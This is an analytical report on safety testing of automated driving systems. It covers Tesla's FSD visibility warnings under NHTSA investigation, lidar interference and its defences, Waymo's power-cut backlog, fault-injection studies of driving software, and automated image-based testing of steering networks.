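On 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA, Tesla started work on an update to degradation detection. Tesla analyzed the nine crashes and found that the update might have affected three of them, though not necessarily prevented them, if the cars had already had it. According to NHTSA, Tesla also announced a "direct photon-counting" capability in April 2025 and said it eliminates the degradation that glare causes. When the agency upgraded the case, it still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

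### From poor visibility to a late warning

The alleged failure begins when the camera's view degrades. Fog lowers the contrast until distant objects fade into the background, and glare can leave a bright patch with no detail.

The software must then detect that it is missing something. This is difficult because an object detector may report no objects both when the road is empty and when fog hides a stopped car. Degradation detection therefore has to assess the quality of the view as well as its contents.

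Finally, the driver needs enough time to act on the warning. A simple calculation shows how much. A car travelling at speed $v$ needs a distance of

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop, where $t$ is the driver's reaction time and $a$ is the braking deceleration. Take a speed of 30 metres per second (108 km/h), hard braking at 7 m/s², and the cautious reaction time of 2.7 seconds that Ul Haq and colleagues used. The car travels 81 metres before the driver brakes and another 64 while braking, 145 metres in all. The warning must therefore come at least 4.8 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle. An alert one second before impact is useless, because the car hits the obstacle before the driver has reacted.

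If fog hides everything beyond 60 metres, automatic braking at the moment an obstacle appears would also fail, because braking alone takes 64 metres. The software has to respond to the fog by slowing the car or handing over control before an obstacle appears. A human driver who can see 60 metres ahead can stop in time only at about 56 km/h or less.

A more sensitive detector would warn earlier but raise more false alarms. Suppose visibility is degraded in one of every 1,000 minutes of driving, and a detector catches 95% of those minutes but also gives an alert in 1% of the others. In 100,000 minutes, it would give 95 correct alerts and 999 false ones. Only about 9% of its alerts would be correct, and drivers soon learn to ignore a warning that is usually false.

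This trade-off may help explain why Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. NHTSA has asked about the change, but Tesla's reasons are not public. The softer alert is less annoying when it is wrong, but without a chime, a driver looking out of the side window won't notice it.

### What a controlled test would measure

In a July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked for measurements that crash reports lack. For clear air, fog, smoke and glare, it requested the greatest distances at which FSD's sensors can detect an object and the system can classify it, for example as a pedestrian or a lorry. It also asked how accurately the system measures relative speed in each condition. The agency wants known values for the conditions, such as fog density or visibility range, because "fog" alone could mean anything from a light haze to near-zero visibility.

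The letter divides the warning process into four intervals:

| Interval | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| From when the fog, dust or glare comes into view until FSD recognises it | FSD continues to rely on a poor view |
| From recognition until FSD decides to stay engaged or disengage | The car may continue at full speed |
| From first detection until an alert | FSD has information that the driver lacks |
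| From the alert until FSD disengages | A short interval gives the driver little time to take over |

A controlled test would use the same car, target and speed each time and change only the visibility. Suppose it found that FSD detects a stopped car at 200 metres in clear air and at 70 metres in fog of a measured density. Given the stopping distance of 145 metres calculated above, a driver who depended on that detection would stop with 55 metres to spare in clear air but would be 75 metres short in the fog. Adding artificial fog to recorded images is cheaper, but it does not show how a real lens and exposure control respond to fog.

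Such a test would not cover ordinary rain or darkness. NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, and wipers and headlights can generally deal with rain and darkness.

Tesla originally had until 12 August 2026 to answer NHTSA's requests. The agency's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those for crash records and past tests. The August deadline still applied to the requests for distances and warning intervals, which were the most useful figures.

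Press coverage up to late November 2026 reports neither a recall nor an end to the investigation. On 21 November, Tesla announced the first release of FSD version 15 to early-access users. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces Tesla's claims of "25x better handling of safety critical cases" and improved speed handling in bad weather. Tesla gave no test conditions, so outsiders cannot check the 25x figure or relate it to degradation detection. In the release notes, Tesla also describes less strict driver monitoring in the faster driving profiles, which could matter if a late warning works only when the driver is attentive.

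### Flashing emergency lights

Light can interfere with a camera even in clear air. *PaniCar* (2025) examines how driver-assistance systems respond to the flashing lights of emergency vehicles. In its main scenario, a distracted driver using such a system approaches a parked emergency vehicle in the dark. The study treats the weakness primarily as a safety problem, because the lights are working as intended, but adds that an attacker could exploit it.

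The study lists the image rate of the products it covers, along with their resolution and functions such as collision warning. Image rate matters because a flashing light affects some images more than others. If a detector loses the parked vehicle for half a second at 108 km/h, the car travels 15 metres before detecting it again. A system could compensate by keeping the vehicle in memory, as the cars in the previous section do with traffic signs. But vehicles move, so a system that keeps one in memory for too long may brake for a vehicle that has already gone.

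It is unclear whether such lights contributed to a recent crash. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Cones, flares and emergency lights marked the scene. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, the driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that it was active. Even if the car's data confirm his account, they may not be enough to separate the effect of the lights from that of the unusual road layout.

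### False and missing lidar returns

Lidar measures distance by timing the echo of a laser pulse. If $t$ is the time between sending the pulse and receiving the echo, and $c$ is the speed of light, the distance is

$$d = \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

A lidar echo that returns after 200 nanoseconds means an object 30 metres away. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) explains that a basic receiver cannot distinguish its own echo from any other light that arrives during the measurement. A foreign pulse after 100 nanoseconds would look like an object at 15 metres. Enough foreign pulses can also mask the real echo, so that the corresponding point disappears from the *point cloud*, the lidar's three-dimensional picture.

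*SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on vehicle sensors, describes how such errors could lead to a crash. Missing returns cause the lidar's object detector to overlook an object. If the vehicle gives lidar more weight than its other sensors, the combined perception system overlooks the object too, and the planning software may then choose a path through it. The review lists other conditions, including that the interference be highly continuous, because an object that vanishes from one scan and reappears in the next is unlikely to cause a collision.

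Interference may also delay detection or distort the vehicle's estimate of its own movement. A vehicle that misjudges its movement can leave its lane even if it has detected every obstacle correctly.

Newer lidars have some protection against interfering signals. Manufacturers originally added it to stop lidars on different vehicles from disturbing one another. *Timing randomization* varies when the lidar sends each pulse, so a foreign signal with a regular rhythm no longer produces a consistent false object. *Pulse fingerprinting* gives the lidar's own pulses a recognisable pattern, so the receiver can reject others. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on lidar, reports that these newer models are still vulnerable, but in different ways from the first generation. Some interference can remove objects from the lidar's output without matching its timing.

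The October 2026 chip study likewise notes that adapted attacks still work against lidars with timing fingerprints. A simplified calculation suggests one reason. If a fingerprint has 16 possible values, a random foreign pulse matches it with probability 1/16. If 20 such pulses arrive during one measurement, the chance that at least one matches is

$$1 - \left(\frac{15}{16}\right)^{20} \approx 72\%$$

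The chip combines two kinds of fingerprint and selects new random values for each shot. As an illustration, 16 values for each kind would give 256 combinations, and the chance of a match would fall to about 8%. Rejecting false pulses does not by itself recover a real echo that they have masked.

*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) addresses that second problem by using the full waveform, a record of the light that reached the sensor over time, to reconstruct the point cloud. The waveform contains information that the finished points lack. Severe interference can turn those points into nearly random noise, which many researchers have considered practically impossible to repair afterwards. Both defences work on the sensor's data, which leaves open how they would affect a car's driving.

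### Lidar interference on the move

A stationary lidar on a bench is easier to disturb than a moving one. *Navigating Threats* describes a study called PLA-LiDAR that aimed to test laser interference between two moving vehicles. More recent work has focused on localization, which is how a vehicle determines its own position. Many vehicles use *scan matching*, which compares the latest point cloud with a map to find the position where the two fit best. False points can make a wrong position fit better than the true one. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) notes that the margin between a vehicle and the lane markings is typically less than a metre, so a small error can put the vehicle in the next lane.

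*SLAMSpoof* claims the first real-world demonstration of such an attack on a lidar-equipped robot during long-distance travel. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) found that false points which change over time could succeed in cities and indoor spaces, where earlier methods often failed. Places full of distinctive shapes should offer some protection, because the many correct points outweigh the false ones.

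Nagata and colleagues also propose a defence that uses inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation and are not affected by a laser pointed at the lidar. If the lidar data show a sideways movement that the inertial sensors did not register, the lidar data may be wrong. They report that this method detected the attacks accurately and reduced the position error. Inertial sensors cannot replace lidar for long, though, because errors in their position estimates grow quickly. A constant error of 0.05 m/s² in measured acceleration becomes a position error of 2.5 metres after ten seconds.

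A robot's lidar and localization software resemble a car's, but a robotaxi also uses cameras, radar and maps, and may give lidar less weight when it disagrees with them. The robot experiment therefore belongs in the fourth grade of evidence.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025), and many traffic lights went dark. Videos showed Waymo's driverless taxis stopping at dark signals with their hazard lights flashing. Some stopped in the middle of a junction, and other drivers had to swerve around them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Waymo had about 1,000 vehicles in the city and suspended service that evening.

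Waymo had planned for traffic signals losing power, a fault outside its vehicles. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may occasionally ask for a confirmation check before it proceeds. The power cut caused so many of these requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited for an answer.

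A safeguard that works for one car can fail for a fleet, because requests for remote help can arrive faster than staff can answer them. Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive five. If a power cut raises the number to 30, the backlog grows by ten a minute. After 15 minutes, 150 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait seven and a half minutes. A closed-loop test of one car at one dark junction would not show this delay, because that car would get its answer immediately.

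Waymo also says that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. This is good evidence that the cars could usually handle them, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of cars that stalled. Waymo is also the only source for the explanation of the backlog. Axios reports that the power cut disrupted mobile networks, which could have delayed requests regardless of how many staff were available.

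FSD and Waymo's service both depend on a person when the software is uncertain. In the Tesla crashes, FSD warned the driver late or not at all. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars requested remote help, but the responses came late. A stopped car is usually safer than one driving at motorway speed with blinded sensors, though Axios points out that hundreds of stopped robotaxis could block emergency services after an earthquake or during a fire.

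Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo responded with a software update that would let its cars cross dark junctions "more decisively", and promised better emergency procedures. Fewer requests to remote staff should shorten the queue, but each car then crosses with one fewer check. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, quoted in a news report carried by LexisNexis, argued that regulators should now require some proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. A useful test would turn off the traffic signals across a simulated city and cut the link to remote staff at the same time.

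## What happens when faults are injected inside the driving computer?

Most faults injected into a driving computer disappear before they change how the car moves. Dangerous faults are rare and depend heavily on timing. The most detailed evidence comes from 2019 simulator experiments on driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu. Newer studies examine faults those experiments left out.

### Flipped bits, false outputs and late messages

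Computers store numbers as patterns of bits, and radiation, heat or ageing can flip a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. The damage depends on which bit flips. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping the last bit of 0.5 changes it by about 0.00000006, but flipping the highest bit of its exponent turns it into roughly $1.7 \times 10^{38}$. A fault injector flips bits deliberately, often in a *register*, which holds a value that the processor is working on. In DriveFI, the tool used in the throttle experiment at the start of this report, Jha and colleagues did not inject faults into memory or caches because they assumed that error-correcting codes protect them.

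A flipped bit may have no effect, or it may crash or freeze the software. It can also cause *silent data corruption*, in which the software continues with a wrong value and raises no alarm. This can be more dangerous than a crash, because a backup computer can detect a crash and take over.

Testers can also replace the output of a whole software module, for example by deleting a pedestrian from the list of obstacles or setting the brake command to zero. This shows directly how the rest of the system responds to the false output. It does not specify what caused the error, since a flipped bit and a programming mistake can produce the same output.

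Timing faults delay, reorder or drop data without changing its values. For example, the planning software may misjudge where a pedestrian is if it receives a position that was accurate one second earlier.

### AVFI and Kayotee

In *AVFI* (2018), Jha, Banerjee and colleagues presented a tool that could inject all these faults into a complete driving system, along with sensor faults and noise in a neural network's learned values. They used the open-source simulator CARLA to test a network that had learned to drive by imitation. When they delayed its commands by 30 frames, or two seconds, traffic violations per kilometre rose sharply. A car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres in that time, so the increase is unsurprising, although they described the delay as "a mere 2 s".

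*Kayotee* (Jha, Tsai and colleagues, 2019) injected faults into NVIDIA's own driving software rather than a research network. It could corrupt processor registers, module outputs or the final commands to the steering, throttle and brakes. Comparing these levels shows where an error disappears. For example, if a false obstacle distance never changes a command, the error must have disappeared in the planning or control software. Testing only the neural networks would miss problems elsewhere in the computer system. The paper cites the researchers' earlier analysis of road-test reports from California, which attributed up to 36% of disengagements (moments when the automated system stopped driving) to such problems and 64% to machine learning.

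### Safety potential

In DriveFI, the safety margin from the throttle experiment is called the *safety potential*:

$$\delta = d_{\text{safe}} - d_{\text{stop}}$$

Here $d_{\text{safe}}$ is the collision-free distance, and $d_{\text{stop}}$ is the stopping distance at the car's maximum comfortable deceleration. The car is safe as long as $\delta$ is positive both ahead and to the side. The edges of the lane count as obstacles, so drifting out of the lane also reduces $\delta$.

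A fault $f$ is *critical* if the car is safe without it and unsafe with it:

$$\delta > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \delta_{\text{do}(f)} \le 0$$

The notation $\text{do}(f)$ means that the tester forces the fault on the system.

In the throttle experiment, the false command came just after another car's lane change had reduced the margin $\delta$ from 20 metres to 2. Assuming a deceleration of 5 m/s², a car travelling at 33.5 metres per second needs $33.5^2 / (2 \times 5)$, or about 112 metres, to stop. An extra 0.3 metres per second adds 2 metres to that distance, which uses up the whole margin. Before the lane change, the car would have had to gain 2.9 metres per second to use up the 20 metres, so the false command would have had to last almost ten times as long, assuming the distance available stayed the same.

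### Predicting a fault's effect

Jha and colleagues defined 41 types of single fault, each of which sets one module output to a specific false value. An Apollo scenario has 2,400 scenes, one for each camera frame, which gives 98,400 possible faults. Simulating them all, at nine minutes each, would take 615 days.

DriveFI reduces this work with a *Bayesian network*, a statistical model in which arrows show which variables influence others. The arrows follow the data through the driving software, from its record of surrounding objects to the raw driving commands, then to the smoothed commands, and then to the car's movement at the next step. The researchers trained the model on simulations without faults and simulations with random faults.

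To predict the effect of a false throttle value, the model fixes the throttle at that value and removes the arrows that lead into it, leaving all other relationships in place. Drivers and driving software normally use a high throttle when the road is clear, so a prediction based only on past cases of high throttle could assume a clear road and classify the fault as harmless. Removing the arrows prevents this, and the prediction still accounts for the car that has just cut in.

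The model then estimates the most likely speed, direction and steering angle one step later. Equations of motion convert these into a new stopping distance, and the fault goes on the list if $\delta$ is now zero or negative. The complete procedure has three steps:

1. Run the scenario without faults and record every variable.
2. Use the model to predict the effect of all 41 faults in every scene.
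3. Run only the faults on the list in the simulator.

The equations leave out skidding, slopes and weather, so the predictions may be too optimistic on a wet road. The method also keeps the traffic fixed and varies only the fault, unlike scenario search, which varies the traffic.

### What the injections found

The researchers ran NVIDIA's DriveAV in three motorway scenarios and Baidu's Apollo 3.0 in three urban ones. They recorded a hazard if the car came within one metre of the nearest obstacle in its path or strayed 0.8 metres from the centre of its lane.

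The reported results for Bayesian selection cover only Apollo. The model selected 561 faults in under four hours, and 460 of them (82%) caused a hazard in the simulator. Of these hazards, 95% were accidents involving a pedestrian and the rest were lane violations. All 460 faults were in 68 of the 7,200 scenes.

Some of those scenes came when the software first detected a pedestrian, so deleting the pedestrian left it with no earlier record to fall back on. Others came when the car began to brake, or in bends where it had no vehicle ahead to follow. One of the three urban scenarios had no other vehicle in the car's lane, and the model found no critical faults there.

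The throttle was the most common target, with 24% of the selected faults. The model never selected a fault in the camera's object classification, probably because the software compares the camera's output with that of other sensors before it acts.

None of the 5,000 random injections caused a hazard. They included 2,400 experiments that flipped bits in the graphics processor (GPU) running DriveAV. About 1.9% of these flips silently changed a driving command, and DriveAV recovered every time. Another 7.35%, almost four times as many, crashed or froze the software. In those cases, the car's safety depended on backup systems, which Jha and colleagues expected to handle the failure but did not test.

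These percentages also exclude the many real disturbances that vanish inside the chip before reaching a register the software is using, because the injector wrote directly into such registers.

### Why most faults disappear

Frequent recalculation limits how long a false value can act. According to Jha and colleagues, production driving software updates its calculations 60 to 100 times a second. If full throttle adds 3 m/s² of acceleration, a false full-throttle command adds 0.03 m/s to the car's speed if it lasts a hundredth of a second, and 12 m/s if it lasts four seconds.

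Filtering reduces the effect of sudden errors in what the car perceives. A Kalman filter, which both software systems use in some form, combines each new measurement with a prediction from earlier ones. If the car has tracked a vehicle 40 metres ahead and a fault produces a single reading of 80 metres, a filter that gives new readings a weight of 20% raises its estimate only to 48 metres. The next correct reading pulls the estimate back towards 40. The controller smooths the driving commands in a similar way.

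The software can also correct an error after it has affected the car. When the researchers forced DriveAV's throttle to a false value for 30 consecutive frames, the car sped up and then braked to lose the extra speed. But in Apollo, 30 frames of maximum throttle caused a hazard because the car had too little time to stop.

Redundancy also helped DriveAV tolerate faults. It has a separate neural network that detects drivable space, which Apollo 3.0 lacks. Repeated false lane types pushed Apollo outside the range of its fault-free runs in 43% of simulations, but DriveAV was much less sensitive to them. The extra network can keep the car away from an obstacle even if a fault deletes it from the main obstacle list.

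These protections work best against brief errors. A persistent fault is harder to filter out because its false readings eventually become the filter's baseline.

### How much faster is Bayesian selection?

Jha and colleagues report that Bayesian selection is 3,690 times as fast as simulating every fault. This is the ratio of the 615 days for simulating them all to the four hours for predicting which ones are dangerous. It excludes the roughly 54 hours the researchers then needed to simulate the selected faults, which bring the total to about 58.

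The 615 days also cover only one scenario, while the 561 selected faults come from three. Testing every fault in all three would take 1,845 days, about 760 times as long as 58 hours. Elsewhere, the paper gives 272 days per scenario for the exhaustive search, which would reduce the ratio to about 340. The saving is large either way, but neither ratio includes the random-injection runs that supplied training data.

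The difference between 460 hazards and none in the random tests probably reflects the kind of fault as well as the method of selection. The researchers' list has 295,200 possible faults for the three scenarios, and at least one in about 640 is hazardous, so a random sample of 5,000 from that list should contain about eight hazards. The random tests found none, probably because many of them used milder faults, such as the 2,400 bit flips.

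The selected faults set the throttle, brake or steering to its minimum or maximum, or doubled or halved quantities such as speed and position. Testing such extreme values is a sensible way to look for the worst case, but a real fault may rarely produce full throttle at exactly the wrong moment. The 82% is the share of the model's warnings that proved correct. To estimate how often hardware faults cause crashes, an engineer would also need to know how often the hardware produces each false value.

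The researchers simulated only the faults on the list, so the number of dangerous faults the model missed is unknown. A developer could estimate it by simulating a random sample of the faults left off the list.

### False perceptions at a junction

Testers can also inject a false perception directly, without reproducing its cause. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) altered the information that a simulated car's perception software sends to its control software, and called the resulting false perceptions *hallucinations*. The car had to cross a junction without traffic lights, using the gaps between five vehicles that had right of way and drove at up to 54 km/h.

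The researchers ran 8,695 simulations with the injection module off and 9,661 with it on. Switching it on multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.09. Collisions rose from roughly 1% of runs to 4%, so they remained uncommon.

| Hallucination | What the control software receives | Collision odds compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | A real vehicle is missing | 5.20 times |
| Blind region | All vehicles in one sector are missing | 4.92 times |
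| Angular drift | Vehicles appear in a rotated position | 2.52 times |
| Phantom | A vehicle that does not exist | 2.23 times |
| Latency | Vehicle positions arrive late | 1.81 times |
| Linear drift | Distances are wrong by a fixed proportion | 1.46 times (not statistically significant) |

The latency results give a better idea of a tolerable delay than AVFI's two seconds. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect on collisions, but 0.58 seconds tripled the odds of a collision. At 54 km/h, a vehicle travels 8.7 metres in 0.58 seconds, which is enough to cover the car's average closest distance to another vehicle in the baseline runs, 8.6 metres.

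Many of the effects depended on the layout of the junction. Rotating the perceived positions by 25° to the right raised the odds of a collision sevenfold, while no rotation to the left had a significant effect, probably because traffic came from the left. When the injected error involved the third crossing vehicle, collisions were less likely than in the baseline. A developer therefore can't use this ranking to decide which perception errors matter most on a motorway.

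The study also reports that hallucinations reduced the average closest distance by 1.6 metres, but they cannot explain the whole reduction. In half of the test conditions, the software made one random draw at the start of each run to determine whether to inject a permanent hallucination. The probability of injection ranged from 1% to 50% and averaged 18.2%, so more than four-fifths of these runs should have contained no hallucination. Even if the closest distance had been zero in every affected run, the average would have fallen by only 18.2% of 8.62 metres, or 1.57 metres. The reported reduction for this group is 1.73 metres, so something else must have differed between the baseline runs and the others.

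The collision results are more convincing because the odds of a collision rise with the amount of injection. The odds did not change significantly at injection probabilities of 1% and 5%, but were 8.5 times the baseline at 50%. Nascimento and colleagues recommend that future studies report how many faults were actually active, which would help resolve the problem with the distances.

The study also used a deliberately simple controller and simulated the car's perception by adding some error to the simulator's true positions. These choices put the study in the fourth grade of evidence. Its method could still help a developer whose perception software changes often, because the developer can test each new version of the control software with the same false outputs.

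### Recent studies of flipped bits

A bit flip in a register usually lasts only a moment, but one in a neural network's stored weights (the values it learned in training) affects every image until the computer reloads the weights. Frequent recalculation gives little protection against a flipped weight because each calculation uses the same wrong value.

*Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (extended version)* (2026) examines such faults in Supercombo, the main network in comma.ai's openpilot. The paper describes openpilot as the only open-source driver-assistance system in production. Its method searches the 100 most influential weights for damaging pairs of bit flips, then looks for the moment when they would do the most harm. The tests run the full openpilot software in the CARLA simulator to show whether an error in the network changes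 the car's motion. Like DriveFI, the method looks for the worst cases, so its results do not show the effect of a typical random fault.

Hardware damage can also affect many weights at once. In *Reliability Analysis techniques for Deep Learning-Based Automotive Perception*, a master's thesis from the Politecnico di Torino, Munir (2026) compared five patterns of corrupted weights in YOLOP, a public network that detects objects, drivable areas and lane lines in a single pass. Corrupting weights in a row, or in a pattern resembling shattered glass, did much more damage than corrupting a single point. Lane-line detection degraded most, while the network's confidence in detected objects changed less. A monitor that tracked only that confidence could therefore miss badly distorted lane lines.

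For each pattern, Munir tested 385 of 204,000 possible configurations. That is enough to estimate a failure rate to within five percentage points at 95% confidence, but too few to rule out rare failures. Even if none of the 385 had failed, the true rate could still be almost 0.8%. Munir leaves closed-loop tests to future work, so the thesis does not show how far the distorted lane lines would make a car drift.

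Researchers often flip one or two bits at a time, but real faults in a GPU may look different. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the logic gates of a production-class GPU for more than three million simulator hours. Some faults turned a value into zero, infinity or NaN ("not a number"). When faults flipped bits, they usually flipped more than one.

This weakens DriveFI's GPU results, which came from single and double bit flips, but it is not obvious whether they overstate or understate the effect of real faults. A fault that changes many bits may cause a larger error, but if the result is infinity, software can easily detect and reject it. A plausible false number, such as a distance of 60 metres instead of 40, is harder to detect.

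*FaultGene* (2026) uses a *hardware-in-the-loop* test, in which physical computing hardware runs the driving software while a simulator supplies the road. The test flips bits in the processors, delays sensor data and shifts the recorded position of a sensor to mimic one knocked out of alignment. If data arrive too late for the perception software to use, the test treats the frame as lost. The test addresses the weakness of software-only simulation that testers had pointed out in interviews with Song and colleagues.

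### What NVIDIA disclosed about its tests

Developers may disclose their findings selectively, as NVIDIA's work with the University of Illinois shows. NVIDIA employees helped write both the Kayotee and DriveFI papers. In the Kayotee paper, Jha and colleagues explained their method but, citing proprietary restrictions, withheld any figures that could reveal the key characteristics of NVIDIA's platform or its susceptibility to faults.

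The DriveFI paper disclosed more, including the rates of silent errors and crashes for NVIDIA's DriveAV and the finding that none of the 2,400 bit flips caused a hazard. But its list of the most dangerous faults and scenes is for Apollo, whose code Baidu had already made public, so readers can learn more about the weaknesses of Baidu's software than of NVIDIA's.

Both teams also ran NVIDIA's software on a development computer instead of the Drive AGX Pegasus, the unit NVIDIA had designed for vehicles. This was practical for testing, but the published crash rate was not measured on the hardware intended for a car.

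Nascimento and colleagues argue that proprietary driving software limits independent safety evaluation. Companies may run many more tests than they publish, for example to comply with ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. To judge a particular car, an outsider would need to know which faults the company injected, how often they changed a driving command, and whether the backup took over after a crash. For DriveAV, the published results partly cover the first two points but do not show whether the backup took over.

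## How are altered driving images produced and judged automatically?

Automated tools make thousands of alterations to recorded or simulated road images and flag those that change a driving network's output too much. The number of failures a tool reports depends heavily on how much change its test oracle tolerates. The published experiments used public or research networks, not a carmaker's own software, so they fall in the fourth grade of evidence.

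### From source image to retest

A complete pipeline has eight steps:

1. Choose a source image, usually a frame from an ordinary drive in clear weather.
2. Transform it, for example by adding fog or blacking out a patch.
3. Set the strength of the change.
4. Check that the result is still a plausible road image and that the correct steering has not changed.
5. Run the network on the image.
6. Apply the oracle to the output.
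7. Group the failures that have the same cause, so that one weakness does not count a thousand times.
8. Retrain the network on some of the altered images and retest it on others.

A mistake at one step distorts the later ones. If the fog added in step 3 hides the road completely, the failure recorded in step 6 will not be useful for judging the network. If steps 7 and 8 treat neighbouring frames from one drive as separate cases, the network will train on images almost identical to those used to retest it, and the improvement will look larger than it is.

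### The first tools, 2017 to 2018

In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) tested three versions of DAVE-2, a steering network that NVIDIA designed. They trained the networks themselves on driving data from Udacity, an online education company that had run a public self-driving competition. DeepXplore brightened or darkened the images, covered part of them with a rectangle, or scattered small black patches over them to imitate dirt on the lens. It used disagreement between the networks as its oracle. If two networks steer left and the other steers right on the same image, at least one is probably wrong. This method needs no human labels, but it requires several networks built for the same task and misses any mistake that all of them make.

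DeepXplore calculates the *gradient*, which shows how a small change in each pixel would affect a network's output, and repeatedly adjusts the image in the direction that increases the disagreement between the networks. This requires white-box access. From 2,000 source images, the tool found 1,720, 1,866 and 1,930 disagreements for the three networks. Because it searched for disagreements deliberately, ordinary changes in daylight should not be expected to cause them at the same rate.

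Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, needed only one network at a time. They tested three that had done well in the Udacity competition (Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch) and used nine transformations: brightness, contrast, shifting, scaling, shearing, rotation, blur, fog and rain. The fog and rain came from photo-editing filters. Their oracle compares the network's angle for the altered image, $\theta_t$, with the angle recorded from a human driver, $\hat\theta$. The test passes if

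$$(\hat\theta - \theta_t)^2 \le \lambda \times \text{MSE}$$

where MSE is the network's mean squared error on the unaltered images and $\lambda$ is a number the tester chooses. The permitted error therefore grows with the network's ordinary error, which reduces false alarms but gives a poor network an easier test. Epoch's MSE was 0.10 and Rambo's was 0.05, so Epoch could stray about 41% further from the human's angle before the tool reported it.

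With $\lambda$ set to 5, DeepTest reported 6,339 erroneous behaviours. Of these, 4,112 (65%) were Rambo's responses to artificial fog, so the total mostly reflects one network and one filter. The researchers checked the reports by hand and judged only 130 (about 2%) to be false alarms, far fewer than Terragni found in language tasks. However, they were evaluating their own tool, and they call the check subjective and approximate.

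Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) objected in *DeepRoad* that DeepTest's weather looked artificial. Its rain was just lines drawn over the picture, whereas real rain also wets the camera and blurs the view. They used a *generative adversarial network*, in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones, which makes the first network's images more convincing as training proceeds. It learned snow and rain from 2,000 frames of YouTube videos and applied them to Udacity's sunny images. The oracle compares the driving network's steering angles for the sunny and altered versions of the same image.

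| Tool | Changes to the image | Oracle | Reported failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Brightness, covered areas | Disagreement between three networks | 1,720 to 1,930 per network |
| DeepTest | Nine transformations, including fog and rain | Distance from the human driver's angle | 6,339 across three networks |
| DeepRoad | Generated snow and rain | Change of more than 10° from the network's own angle | 23,453 across three networks |

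The counts in the last column can't be used to rank the tools, because the tools used different images, networks and tolerances. Duplicates also inflate the counts. Pei and colleagues warn that anyone can multiply the failures by making tiny changes to an image that already fails. When they set their tool to favor variety in a test on handwritten digits, it found 776 disagreements instead of 871. The smaller set was probably more useful, because its images differed from their sources by 19% more on average.

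### Neuron coverage

Programmers often measure how thorough a test is by *code coverage*, the share of a program's lines that the test runs. This is of little use for neural networks. Pei and colleagues found that ten random images ran all the code of each driving network while activating less than 4% of its neurons, the small computing units that make up the network. They proposed measuring the neurons instead:

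$$\text{neuron coverage} = \frac{\text{neurons that at least one test image activates}}{\text{all neurons in the network}}$$

A neuron counts as active if its output exceeds a threshold. Suppose a network has 1,000 neurons. The first image activates 300, and the second activates 250, including 200 that the first also activated. Together they activate 350, so coverage is 35%. Testers hope that an image which activates new neurons also tests behaviour that earlier images did not.

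DeepTest uses coverage to decide which combinations of transformations to keep. Starting from 100 source images, the tool made 254 images that activated 88% of the neurons in one part of Chauffeur. Without this guidance, 7,000 altered images activated only 75%. A tool can therefore raise coverage efficiently, but doing so helps only if higher coverage leads to more failures.

The early evidence for that was thin. Tian and colleagues showed that coverage varied with the steering angle, but not that it varied with steering errors. Even the correlation with steering angle was strong only for Epoch, at 0.78, and was about −0.1 for Rambo and Chauffeur. Full coverage can also be reached too early to be a useful signal to stop testing. Pei and colleagues activated every neuron outside the final, fully connected layers of their driving networks from 12 source images, in about 12 seconds.

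Later studies tested the link more directly, mostly on networks that classify small images. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that coverage and robustness had either no significant correlation or a negative one. In *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020), an experiment with 200 test sets gave a correlation of −0.54 between a newer coverage measure and the share of adversarial examples, meaning that sets with higher coverage tended to contain fewer inputs that fooled the network. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared several coverage measures with the number of faults each test set exposed and concluded that the measures are "not a good indicator of fault detection".

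Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) confirmed in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* that coverage-driven methods find fewer defects than gradient-based ones. But retraining a network on gradient-based examples did not repair the defects that the coverage-driven method had found, so the two methods seem to expose different weaknesses. A developer could reasonably use both to generate images, but should not present a high coverage score as evidence of safety.

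### How much change should a test tolerate?

In a metamorphic test of steering, the tester chooses the tolerance $\tau$. If $f(x)$ is the angle for a clear image and $f(x')$ the angle for the same image with fog, the test passes when

$$|f(x') - f(x)| \le \tau$$

The table below gives four invented results, with the verdict on each at three tolerances. A real tester would not have the information in the safety column.

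| Scene | Clear | Fog | Change | Is the foggy angle safe? | τ = 0.5° | τ = 2.5° | τ = 5° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 0.0° | 0.8° | 0.8° | Yes | False alarm | Pass | Pass |
| Wide bend | 6.0° | 9.0° | 3.0° | Yes | False alarm | False alarm | Pass |
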